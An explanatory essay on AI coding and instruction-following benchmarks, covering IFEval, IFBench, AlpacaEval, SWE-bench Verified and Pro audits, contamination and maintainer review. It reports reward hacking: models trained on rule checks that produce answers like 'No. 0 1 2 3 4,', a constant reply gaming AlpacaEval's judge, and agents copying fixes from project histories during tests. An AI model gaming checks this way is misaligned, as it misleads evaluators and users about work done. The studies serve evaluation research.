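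SWE-bench's influence on how much people invested in coding agents is much less clear. The mini-SWE-agent page says that SWE-bench and SWE-agent "helped kickstart the coding agent revolution", but the people behind that page made both. Xia and colleagues describe the wave of agents in 2024 as inspired by Devin, a commercial product. Devin's makers had published its SWE-bench score, so the product and the benchmark promoted each other. The Kimi-Dev paper says researchers gathered around SWE-bench because its tasks were difficult, came with an automatic grader, and reflected work of real economic value. SWE-bench's designers can take credit for the grader, but the economic value of the work would have attracted companies even without the benchmark.

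SWE-RL suggests how agents might have been trained without SWE-bench. Its training used past repairs recorded on GitHub and a simple text comparison, and needed neither SWE-bench's grader nor its method of installing projects. Companies could have discovered that approach on their own. But Wei and colleagues still relied on SWE-bench Verified to find out whether it had worked.

Codex and Claude Code kept growing after OpenAI dropped Verified in February 2026, which suggests that the benchmark had not been sustaining investment in coding agents. Researchers also kept building coding tests. In May, the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, which requires a model to write substantial software from scratch. *CUA-SWE* (2026), published in September, combines programming with operating software on a screen.

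This is what the demand view predicts, and it counts against any claim that coding investment depended on one benchmark. But companies could still compete on public coding scores, since OpenAI had SWE-Bench Pro and Anthropic kept publishing Verified results. Growth in users and revenue could also reflect investments from a year earlier. A better test would compare what companies spent on coding environments before and after February 2026, but they don't publish those figures.

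SWE-bench's format has lasted better than its reputation. CUA-SWE adds graphical interfaces to the task but still grades agents by running fixed tests on the software they produce.

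## What instruction-following tests taught models to do

Researchers turned both SWE-bench's grader and tests of whether a model follows instructions into training rewards. The instruction-following tests are much simpler, so it is easier to see what the models learned from them.

Most instructions are hard to grade automatically. People disagree about whether a reply has "a funny tone", and having them judge thousands of replies is slow and expensive. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues therefore limited their test, IFEval, to rules that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden word, or a ban on commas. They chose 25 kinds of rule that they thought were either easy to check or common in real use.

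The test has 541 prompts, each of which adds one to three randomly chosen rules to a simple request such as "write an essay". A language model removed illogical prompts and varied the wording, and then people checked every prompt by hand.

IFEval produces four scores, because there are two ways to check a rule and two ways to count the results. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the reply and counts a rule as followed if any of them passes. The eight versions are the original and copies without the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, or any combination of these. Scoring by instruction gives the share of all rules that the model followed, while scoring by prompt gives the share of prompts in which it followed every rule.

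Suppose a model must write an email inviting a colleague to a party, using no commas and ending with the exact words "P.S. I do like the cake". The model starts with the line "Sure, here it is:" and then writes an email that obeys both rules. Under strict scoring, the response fails the first rule because of the comma after "Sure". Under loose scoring, it passes because the scorer checks a copy with the first line removed, which has no commas.

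| | No commas | Exact ending | Score by instruction | Score by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fail | Pass | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Loose | Pass | Pass | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

Loose scoring can pass a reply despite a harmless introduction, but it can also pass one that really failed, such as a reply over its word limit, because deleting a line may bring it under. In the first results, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the rules under strict scoring and obeyed every rule in 76.9% of the prompts. Its loose scores were about two points higher.

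None of the four scores depends on whether the email is a good invitation, or an invitation at all.

### From rules to rewards

A program that can grade a reply can also reward a model during reinforcement learning. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues took requests from a public set of training prompts and attached up to six rules to each. The model wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and each reply earned a reward for the rules it satisfied. The researchers kept a list of rules that contradict each other so that no prompt would combine them.

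Developers were already training for IFEval's rules by then. The training data for one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, included artificial examples generated using rules from IFEval's list. By 2025, some models small enough to run on a phone scored over 80% on the test.

Pyatkin and colleagues wanted to know whether these models had learned to follow precise instructions in general or only the 25 kinds in IFEval. They built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that add 58 new kinds of rule to requests from real users. Some of the rules came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to test basic skills such as counting and copying. One rule requires a response to contain two statements for every question, and another forbids consecutive words that start with the same letter.

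Models that did well on IFEval did much worse on IFBench. Under strict prompt-level scoring, *STAIF* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 at 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench, and DeepSeek-v3.2 at 86.4% and 39.7%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted, learning IFEval's particular rules rather than the general skill.

The drop alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers also chose the new rules to be difficult. Using only words whose length is a prime number would be hard even for a model built without IFEval in mind. Their training experiments provide better evidence. A model trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, did worse than models whose training had covered the tested range.

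Training on more varied rules helped models follow unfamiliar ones. The researchers wrote 29 further kinds of rule for training, none of which is in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's 25. After this training, a small open model called Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. In *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning with five types of rule also improved a model's performance on types it hadn't practiced.

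Scores have risen a lot since then. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the top IFBench score, 83.3%, in *IFBench Benchmark* from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. IFEval scores have little room left to improve, since the best open model on LLM Stats had 95.0% in June.

But some of the strongest models did poorly on IFBench. Ai2 (2026), which developed the test, reported in May that the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, while GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, though. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that AI companies train heavily on coding and tool use because those gains tend to carry over to other tasks, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. If so, not every leading company chose to compete on IFBench, even though it was well known and had a free training set,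 which is evidence against the idea that public tests alone decide where effort goes.

### When another model is the judge

Counting commas doesn't measure whether a reply is useful, so many developers also use tests in which a second language model acts as judge. One of the best known, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

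The judge strongly favored long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this by testing GPT-4 Turbo against itself, which normally gives a win rate of 50%. Telling the tested copy to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's past choices:

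P(tested model wins) = logistic(*M* + *φ* · tanh(*d*/*s*) + *I*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. *M* represents how good the tested model is compared with its opponent, and *I* adjusts for the difficulty of the particular instruction. The middle term represents the effect of length, where *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is how strongly length affects the judge's choices. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less than the one before. Setting *d* to zero removes the middle term, and the formula then estimates how often the model would win if both answers were the same length.

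With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected rankings were also slightly closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues point out that we would expect this if those models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

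Correcting for length didn't make the judge reliable. Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a program written to give the same irrelevant reply to every instruction could reach a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%.

### Obeying the rule and losing the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on rules could make a model's answers worse. One of their prompts asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and requires a reply of at least 972 words that uses the word "interview" at least five times and includes several other unrelated words. A model trained too hard on rules repeated the required words in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers or prices. When GPT-4.1 judged the replies without seeing the rules, it rated the model higher before the training than after.

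*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers added a rule that the reply must contain exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but received a quality rating of 2.00. All the models they compared answered well without rules, but when rules were added, the models that obeyed most often tended to give the worst answers.

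Several groups have tried to train models to follow rules without making their answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues added a bonus for replies that also scored well with a separate model of human preferences. In *LIFT* (2026), Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues instead trained models on document-writing tasks and based most of the reward on whether the document contained the required content.

Yoon and colleagues' method doesn't need a second model. Before training, the model writes one reply with the rules and one without them, and a program records how probable each reply is, word by word, as an answer to the request without the rules. During training, a reply that satisfies a rule earns a bonus if its probability lies between those two values. A less probable reply gets only the ordinary reward. A more probable one gets no reward, because a model can make its text very predictable by repeating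 itself.

The table compares these methods with training that rewards only the rules. AdvancedIF is a test that grades replies against criteria written by experts.

| Study and model | Reward | IFBench before and after | Answer quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues, Tülu 3 | Rules only | 25.5% → 44.6% | AlpacaEval: 33.5% → 21.3% |
| Same | Rules and preference model | 25.5% → 30% | AlpacaEval: 33.5% → 31.6% |
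| Yoon and colleagues, average of five setups | Rules only | 27.0% → 44.9% | Judge's rating out of 10: 4.51 → 2.96 |
| Same | Rules and probability bonus | 27.0% → 34.6% | Judge's rating out of 10: 4.51 → 4.59 |
| Goldstein and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Rules only | 27.0% → 43.0% | AdvancedIF: 39.2% → 37.4% |
| Same | Mostly content | 27.0% → 27.8% | AdvancedIF: 39.2% → 40.1% |

In all three studies, the method that protected the answers gained less than half as much on IFBench as training on rules alone. Much of the improvement from that training therefore probably came from neglecting the request. Goldstein and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for this than the other two, because their model was also trained on different kinds of rules.

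Models that judge answers tend to prefer long ones, so some of the measured decline in quality may simply reflect shorter replies. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, training on rules alone cut the median reply from 114 words to 28.5. But the researchers also found replies that contained little more than the required words and would be useless to any reader.

Even when training rewarded content, models improved mainly on the test they were trained for. Goldstein and colleagues' training raised a model's score on their own benchmark by 39.9 points, but raised its scores on two outside tests by less than one point each.

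### Long prompts with conditions and tools

IFBench prompts contain one or two rules, whereas the instructions that developers write for agents often run to several pages. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines the instructions of 50 existing agents, including the programming tool Cursor, with realistic user requests. The resulting 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. The rules cover format, content and tool use (for example, a ban on internet access). A program checks the simple rules, GPT-4o judges those that depend on meaning, and some require both.

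The best model followed every rule in only 27.2% of the prompts. OpenAI's o1-mini followed the largest share of individual rules, 59.8%, but did much worse on rules about tools (43.2%) and rules that apply only under certain conditions (37.5%). These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

To find out why conditions caused trouble, the researchers took the conditional rules that models had broken and restated them without the conditions. The models then succeeded in more than 30% of the cases, which suggests that in those cases they had been able to follow the rule but had misjudged whether it applied. The most common tool errors were using forbidden tools and failing to use required ones.

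If a model had a 59.8% chance of obeying each of twelve rules, independently of the others, it would obey all twelve less than 1% of the time. But o1-mini followed every rule in 26.9% of the prompts, so its failures must have been concentrated in the harder ones. Length was part of the difficulty, and hardly any model replied perfectly to prompts of more than 6,000 words.

AgentIF is closer to real agent work than IFEval, but it still measures how well a reply follows the rules, not whether an agent finishes the job. Agent developers also still use the shorter tests. For example, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small agent model, uses IFBench as one of its measures of instruction following.

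### Compliance compared with a working result

SWE-bench and IFEval both reward what a program can check, but a model can pass IFEval's checks without doing the task. An agent that submits an empty patch on SWE-bench gets nothing, because at least one hidden test fails until the program's behavior changes. IFEval's ban on commas could accompany any request, so a model can obey it while ignoring the request. The IFEval prompt also states exactly what the grader will check, whereas an agent on SWE-bench has to work out what the correct behavior is. A SWE-bench score is therefore evidence that an agent can produce working code, at least to the extent that the tests cover it, but an IFEval score is evidence only that a model's replies have the required form.

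AlpacaEval at least tries to measure whether the whole answer is good, but it depends on a judge that developers can learn to please.

Correct form is still useful. If a company passes a model's output to another program, one misplaced bracket can stop the process, and an editor with room for 200 words can't print 300. Ai2 points out that people often make several demands at once and that missing one can ruin the answer. Qi and colleagues call following instructions a prerequisite for agents. An agent that ignores a ban on internet access could be dangerous even if it does everything else well.

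The scores also seem to reflect something more stable than a few memorized rules. *ComplexIF* (2026) describes a harder test in which the rules build up over several turns of conversation. Seven open models scored only 46% to 67% of their IFBench scores on it, but they ranked in roughly the same order.

These are good reasons to require a minimum level of compliance, but weaker reasons to prefer a model that scores 83% over one that scores 58%, since the higher score may come partly from worse answers.

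### Instructions that rest on a mistake

Following an instruction is a different skill from noticing that something is wrong with it. Suppose a user mistakenly believes that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and asks a model to explain why in exactly three sentences. A check that only counts sentences will pass any three-sentence reply, whether it invents an explanation or corrects the mistake, and will fail a correction that takes four.

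Test designers also try to remove prompts that a model might reasonably object to. Zhou and colleagues deleted illogical ones. Pyatkin and colleagues had people check that each rule suited its request, and looked for pairs that a model couldn't satisfy together. This makes sense in a test of obedience, because a program can't grade a reply to a contradictory prompt. But it also means that a model gets no credit for recognizing a bad instruction. SWE-bench Verified has a similar gap. Its screeners discarded tasks with unclear descriptions, so an agent has little reason to question the ones that remain.

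Training on rules could make models less willing to object, because it rewards a model for following a rule but not for explaining why the rule is a bad idea and then breaking it. However, none of these studies measured whether trained models challenged mistaken instructions less often.

AgentIF's conditional rules come closest to testing this kind of judgment, because a model has to decide whether a rule applies. But the person who wrote the prompt has already said what to look for. A scientist who doesn't know that an instrument is faulty can't include a rule about the fault when asking an agent to analyze its readings. The agent would have to notice on its own that the readings make no sense and say so.

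## Whether SWE-bench scores measure skill at software

A SWE-bench score is a reliable measure of skill only if the hidden tests judge repairs correctly and the agent works out each repair instead of remembering it. In February 2026, OpenAI reported serious problems with both the tests and memorization in SWE-bench Verified, the subset it had screened in 2024.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

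OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks for review, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable programmer.

The most common flaw was an overly narrow test, which accepted only one way of writing the solution. In the task pylint-4551, a user asks for a diagram-drawing tool to use Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer put part of the change in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The task description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.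 Jimenez and colleagues had a filter for this kind of case, but the task passed both that filter and the human screening.

Other tests were too broad, checking for behavior the task description didn't mention. The task sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three separate problems with a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of them, a missing solution at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

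Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with OpenAI researchers Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins, lists 82 flawed tasks: 49 with narrow tests, 26 with wide tests and seven with other problems. Watkins explained that such flaws are much easier to find when a reviewer can compare the tests with a capable agent's best attempt. Reviewers in 2024 had no such attempts because the best agents then solved only a third of the tasks.

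### Scores above the apparent ceiling

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score 83.6%. The best published score in February was 80.9%, so the leading models seemed to have almost nothing left to gain.

Scores then rose well past that level. On September 1, 2026, the Vals AI leaderboard, which runs nearly all models in the same small scaffold, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Sixteen models scored above 84%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because it no longer separates new models. Claude Opus 5's score means it passed 485 tasks. Only 418 tasks remain without the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered nearly or completely impossible, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82.

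One explanation is that many of these tasks were solvable. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. A programmer who knows a project's naming conventions can sometimes guess what its developers would call a new function, and `get_annotation` is an ordinary name. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original creators put the realistic ceiling at 87% to 95%, which implies that they considered far fewer tasks impossible than OpenAI did, but the top three models have scored above even 95%.

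The other explanation is that the models had seen the answers in training. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a model can produce the same patch by guessing correctly or by remembering the answer.

### What the models remembered

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because AI companies train on public code and every SWE-bench task comes from a public project, where the fix has been online for years. Benchmark designers often add a marker string to their files so that companies can filter them out of training data, but as Glaese pointed out, the original GitHub pages don't have one.

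OpenAI noticed the problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 of the tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to implement it.

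To find out how far SWE-bench Verified had leaked into models' training data, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns per task. It could change its questions, the background instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply, adapting its approach as it went. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model had produced that wasn't in the question. A second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

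All three models reproduced solutions. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the condition that the developers had added to Django's login code and named the right file and method. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the Astropy project word for word, along with the four lines of code that the fix affected.

The example for Gemini 3 Flash was the username bug, django-11099. Given only the identifier, the model described the problem and wrote out the gold patch, including the line numbers. It incorrectly said that Grosse's report had proposed a pattern beginning with `^`, which the developer eventually used, when the report had proposed `\A`. The model had evidently memorized the repair better than the request. It could have learned the final pattern from any recent copy of Django, but to connect that pattern with the number 11099, its training data must have included the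 pull request, the benchmark, or a page that discussed one of them.

Reproducing a patch proves that a model has seen the material, but not that it needed to. A model that can recite a one-character repair to a username pattern could very likely have worked it out too. Reproducing the patch also doesn't show that the model uses the memory during an ordinary run, without prompts to recall it. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, found that a memorized patch doesn't help when the model misjudges where the fault is and puts the patch in the wrong place. The `edit_only` case is better evidence that memory affects scores, because the model recalled something during the task that the tests required.

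OpenAI published one example for each model but didn't say how many tasks each could reproduce. If all 31 of the near-impossible passes it reported for GPT-5.2 depended on memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to the score, which is a rough limit for that part of the effect. Memory could also have helped with sound tasks, but the audit doesn't measure that.

### How much familiarity is worth

Two academic studies tried to measure the effect more directly. For *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but none of the code, and asked which file contained the fault. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in Verified, 69% of other tasks from the original SWE-bench, and 59% of a set of mostly newer issues from the same twelve projects. On issues from seven other popular Python projects,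 such as pandas and NumPy, no model scored above the mid-50s. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded issues that mentioned a file path.

Some of this is legitimate knowledge of the projects, since an experienced Django developer could also guess the file from a bug report. The screening for Verified also favored clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. But knowledge of the projects alone does not easily explain the decline from old issues to new ones within the same projects.

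In another of their experiments, models saw only the code just before the lines to be repaired, with no description of any bug. The share of tasks in which a model completed at least one repaired passage exactly as the developers had written it ranged from 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus). Many SWE-bench repairs are only a few lines long, so a model will sometimes match one by chance. Running the experiment on other projects would have shown how often that happens, but the researchers didn't do this.

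In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the code that agents are tested on. Their software renames files, classes and functions throughout a project, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rephrases the issue, shuffles the order of definitions in the relevant files, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing what it does. The bug and the tests stay the same. An agent should do worse on the disguised version if it relies on recognizing the project rather than understanding the code.

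| Model and tasks | Original code | Disguised code | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks with the most evidence of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, all of Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1, all of Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, all of Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

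The new names caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own in the three models tested this way. Rephrasing the issue made almost no difference. More than 80% of the agents' additional actions were for exploring the code, and few were for editing or testing. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch. DeepSeek's model, which explored the most, lost the fewest points.

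The last row of the table is only weak evidence that the disguise doesn't simply make tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 new tasks, and it would have solved just four or five fewer if it had lost the same proportion as on Verified. A difference that small, in one model, can't rule out that the disguise adds difficulty. Chen and colleagues also seem to have run their models in weak configurations. GPT-5.1 scored 69.8% in Vals AI's tests with the same scaffold, 25 points higher than in theirs, and a model that reasons for longer may depend less on recognizing the code.

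Even if the drops in score are accurate, they measure familiarity with a project, and memorized solutions are only one part of that. A programmer who has worked on Django for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. A model's familiarity with Django is an advantage for a company whose programmers use it, but the score on disguised code is probably the better guide for a company with its own private code.

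AI companies now acknowledge in their own announcements that models may have memorized benchmark problems. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes OpenAI's April 2026 release of GPT-5.5, which includes a note on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic says in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its screens for memorization flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Ganhotra objects that the companies know enough to add these footnotes but still advertise the scores, and wants every leaderboard to come with a record of its audits.

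### Patches that pass and are wrong

OpenAI's February audit looked at tasks that a model tended to fail, so it was bound to find tests that were too strict. Several academic groups found tests that were too weak by examining patches that had passed.

The simplest check on the scores is to run all of a project's tests on the patches that passed, since the grader uses only some of the test files. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) did this for three agents and found that 7.8% of their passing patches failed.

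They then looked for errors that none of the developers' tests caught. A language model compared each passing patch with the gold patch and tried to write tests on which the two would give different results. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. An issue can have several reasonable solutions, so a difference isn't necessarily an error. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect, which raised the agents' scores by a little over six points.

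One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra package. If a user turned off automatic evaluation and then created a point with ordinary coordinates, SymPy raised an error saying the coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the tests, but it also let users create points that did have imaginary coordinates.

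Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests more aggressively. They had GPT-5 write tests for code that the existing tests never reached. They then had it create subtly wrong patches that still passed, and write more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

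Strengthened tests can be too strict. In one Django task, the new tests rejected 25 patches that failed when a database password was a number instead of text. The gold patch handles that case, but the original tests didn't cover it, and programmers could disagree about whether it matters. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests and also report results without strengthening the tests for those 53 tasks. An earlier, less strict method, *UTBoost* (2025), rejected far fewer of the same patches.

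| Tests used | Passing patches judged wrong | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, three agents | about 11% (estimate) | about 6 points |
| UTBoost, top 30 agents | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| Yu and colleagues, without the 53 disputed tasks | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
| Yu and colleagues, after correcting those tasks | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The estimates differ so much because some groups looked harder for errors than others, and they counted different things as wrong. Wang and colleagues' figure is the most reliable, since people checked a sample of the patches and counted only clear errors, but the sample was small and the agents they tested are now old. None of these groups asked whether a project's maintainers would accept the patches, which is a stricter standard than correctness.

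Some tasks also include the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an audit by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches that SWE-agent had produced with GPT-4. In 32.67% of the cases, the issue description contained the complete solution. Such tasks are realistic, since users sometimes suggest a repair when they report a bug, as Grosse did, but an agent that copies the suggestion hasn't shown that it can find a repair by itself. *BenchChecker* examined 25 tasks that models had failed and whose patches the models had apparently not seen before, and found no explicit hints in the descriptions.

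### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which also covers languages other than Python. Testing with the same interrogation method had shown only rare, mild signs of contamination in Pro, and no model had produced a complete gold patch. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. First, AI agents based on Codex examined each task repeatedly, running tests and reading the surrounding code to see whether a missing detail could reasonably be inferred, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249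 broken, or 34.1%. Both figures could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Strict tests and vague descriptions were again common, and some descriptions pointed toward the wrong behavior. This time OpenAI also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues had already tried their method on 150 Pro tasks and found that scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified. A benchmark can therefore be much harder for agents without having better tests.

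Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so they don't lower the ceiling on Pro. That leaves roughly a quarter of the benchmark where a correct solution might fail, and an agent that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 75% to 77%. Claude Mythos 5's 80.3% is also above its benchmark's ceiling, though by much less than the top scores on Verified.

On Pro, agents could also obtain the answer during the test. The Center for AI Safety found that some agents with unrestricted command-line access looked up the finished repair in the project's version history or on the internet. It blocked both routes in its own runs but warned that more capable models might find others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from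 project histories. Such copying inflates scores as contamination does, but it is a separate problem because the model need not have seen the repair in training.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction came out alongside a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, R&D World listed its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 58.6% on Pro, more than 20 points behind the best Claude models. But self-interest doesn't explain the February decision well. Latent Space noted at the time that OpenAI was endorsing a test on which it trailed its rivals. OpenAI had also begun by exposing contamination in its own model. Outsiders can't check either audit task by task because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI never released its labels for individual tasks.

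### Errors in opposite directions

Unfairly strict tests understate an agent's skill, while weak tests, remembered solutions and copied repairs overstate it. These errors may have partly canceled out in 2024 and 2025. An agent that scored 50% might have lost several points to strict tests and gained several from weak ones, and nobody could say which effect was larger.

Claude Opus 5 scores 97%, so overly strict tests can be lowering its score by at most three points, while weak tests and memory could be raising it by ten or more. These errors can't cancel out, so the top scores on SWE-bench Verified are almost certainly too high as estimates of how often these models would correctly fix similar bugs in unfamiliar code. That doesn't mean the models are poor programmers. When a model translated half a million lines of Bun into Rust, there was no existing Rust version for it to remember.

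### Whether the rankings survive

Defenders of benchmarks argue that a test can still compare models even when its absolute scores mean little. This is true of SWE-bench if its flaws affect every agent about equally.

The audits of weak tests partly support this. Yu and colleagues measured how closely the order of the top 30 agents before the tests were strengthened matched the order afterward, on a scale where 1 means no change. The figure was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with their own much harsher tests, so the original tests had put agents in roughly the right order, even among systems with similar scores. The first-placed agent did drop to fifth, but the top five had been within 2.4 points, or 12 tasks, of one another, so small corrections could easily reorder them. UTBoost's corrections removed seven passes from an Amazon agent that had led the Verified leaderboard with 55% and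 three from the runner-up, which had 54.2%, leaving them tied at 268 tasks.

Familiarity is a bigger threat to the rankings, because models differ in how much they rely on it. GPT-5.4-mini was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 before Chen and colleagues disguised the code, and slightly behind afterward. DeepSeek's model led by a wide margin both times. OpenAI found remembered solutions in models from all three companies it examined, but without counts for each model, nobody can tell whether the models benefit equally.

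Verified was therefore a reasonable way to tell a model that solved 40% of the tasks from one that solved 70%, but a poor way to choose among the leading models. The ten best models on Vals AI's list are within five points of each other, a gap of 25 tasks, which is less than a third of the number that OpenAI's engineers found to be flawed. Glaese, of OpenAI, said the benchmark had been very valuable when models solved about a fifth of it and still measures something useful, but that further gains had come to depend on whether an agent could guess what to call a function.

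## Whether patches that pass are usable work

A patch can fix the reported bug and pass every test, but maintainers who review it before merging may still send it back because it is long-winded, ignores the project's conventions or causes trouble elsewhere. SWE-bench has no such review. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches that the benchmark counts as correct.

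### What four maintainers accepted

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. About 265 had passed the tests, and the rest served as a check on the grader. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would with real contributions, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a patch came from a model or a person.

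Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR treats this as a competent human's score and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accept an agent's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

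On average, the agents' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points) and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These gaps imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that, even allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

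The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, and METR doesn't include this in its margin of error. But an error that large would still leave a gap of about 16 or 30 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. The measured gap may be somewhat too large if maintainers accepted some of the human patches because they recognized them, since those patches are already part of their projects.

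Strictness about finishing touches doesn't fully explain the gap. METR also asked how far each patch had progressed toward being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted any patch that reached 80% as a success, the agents still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

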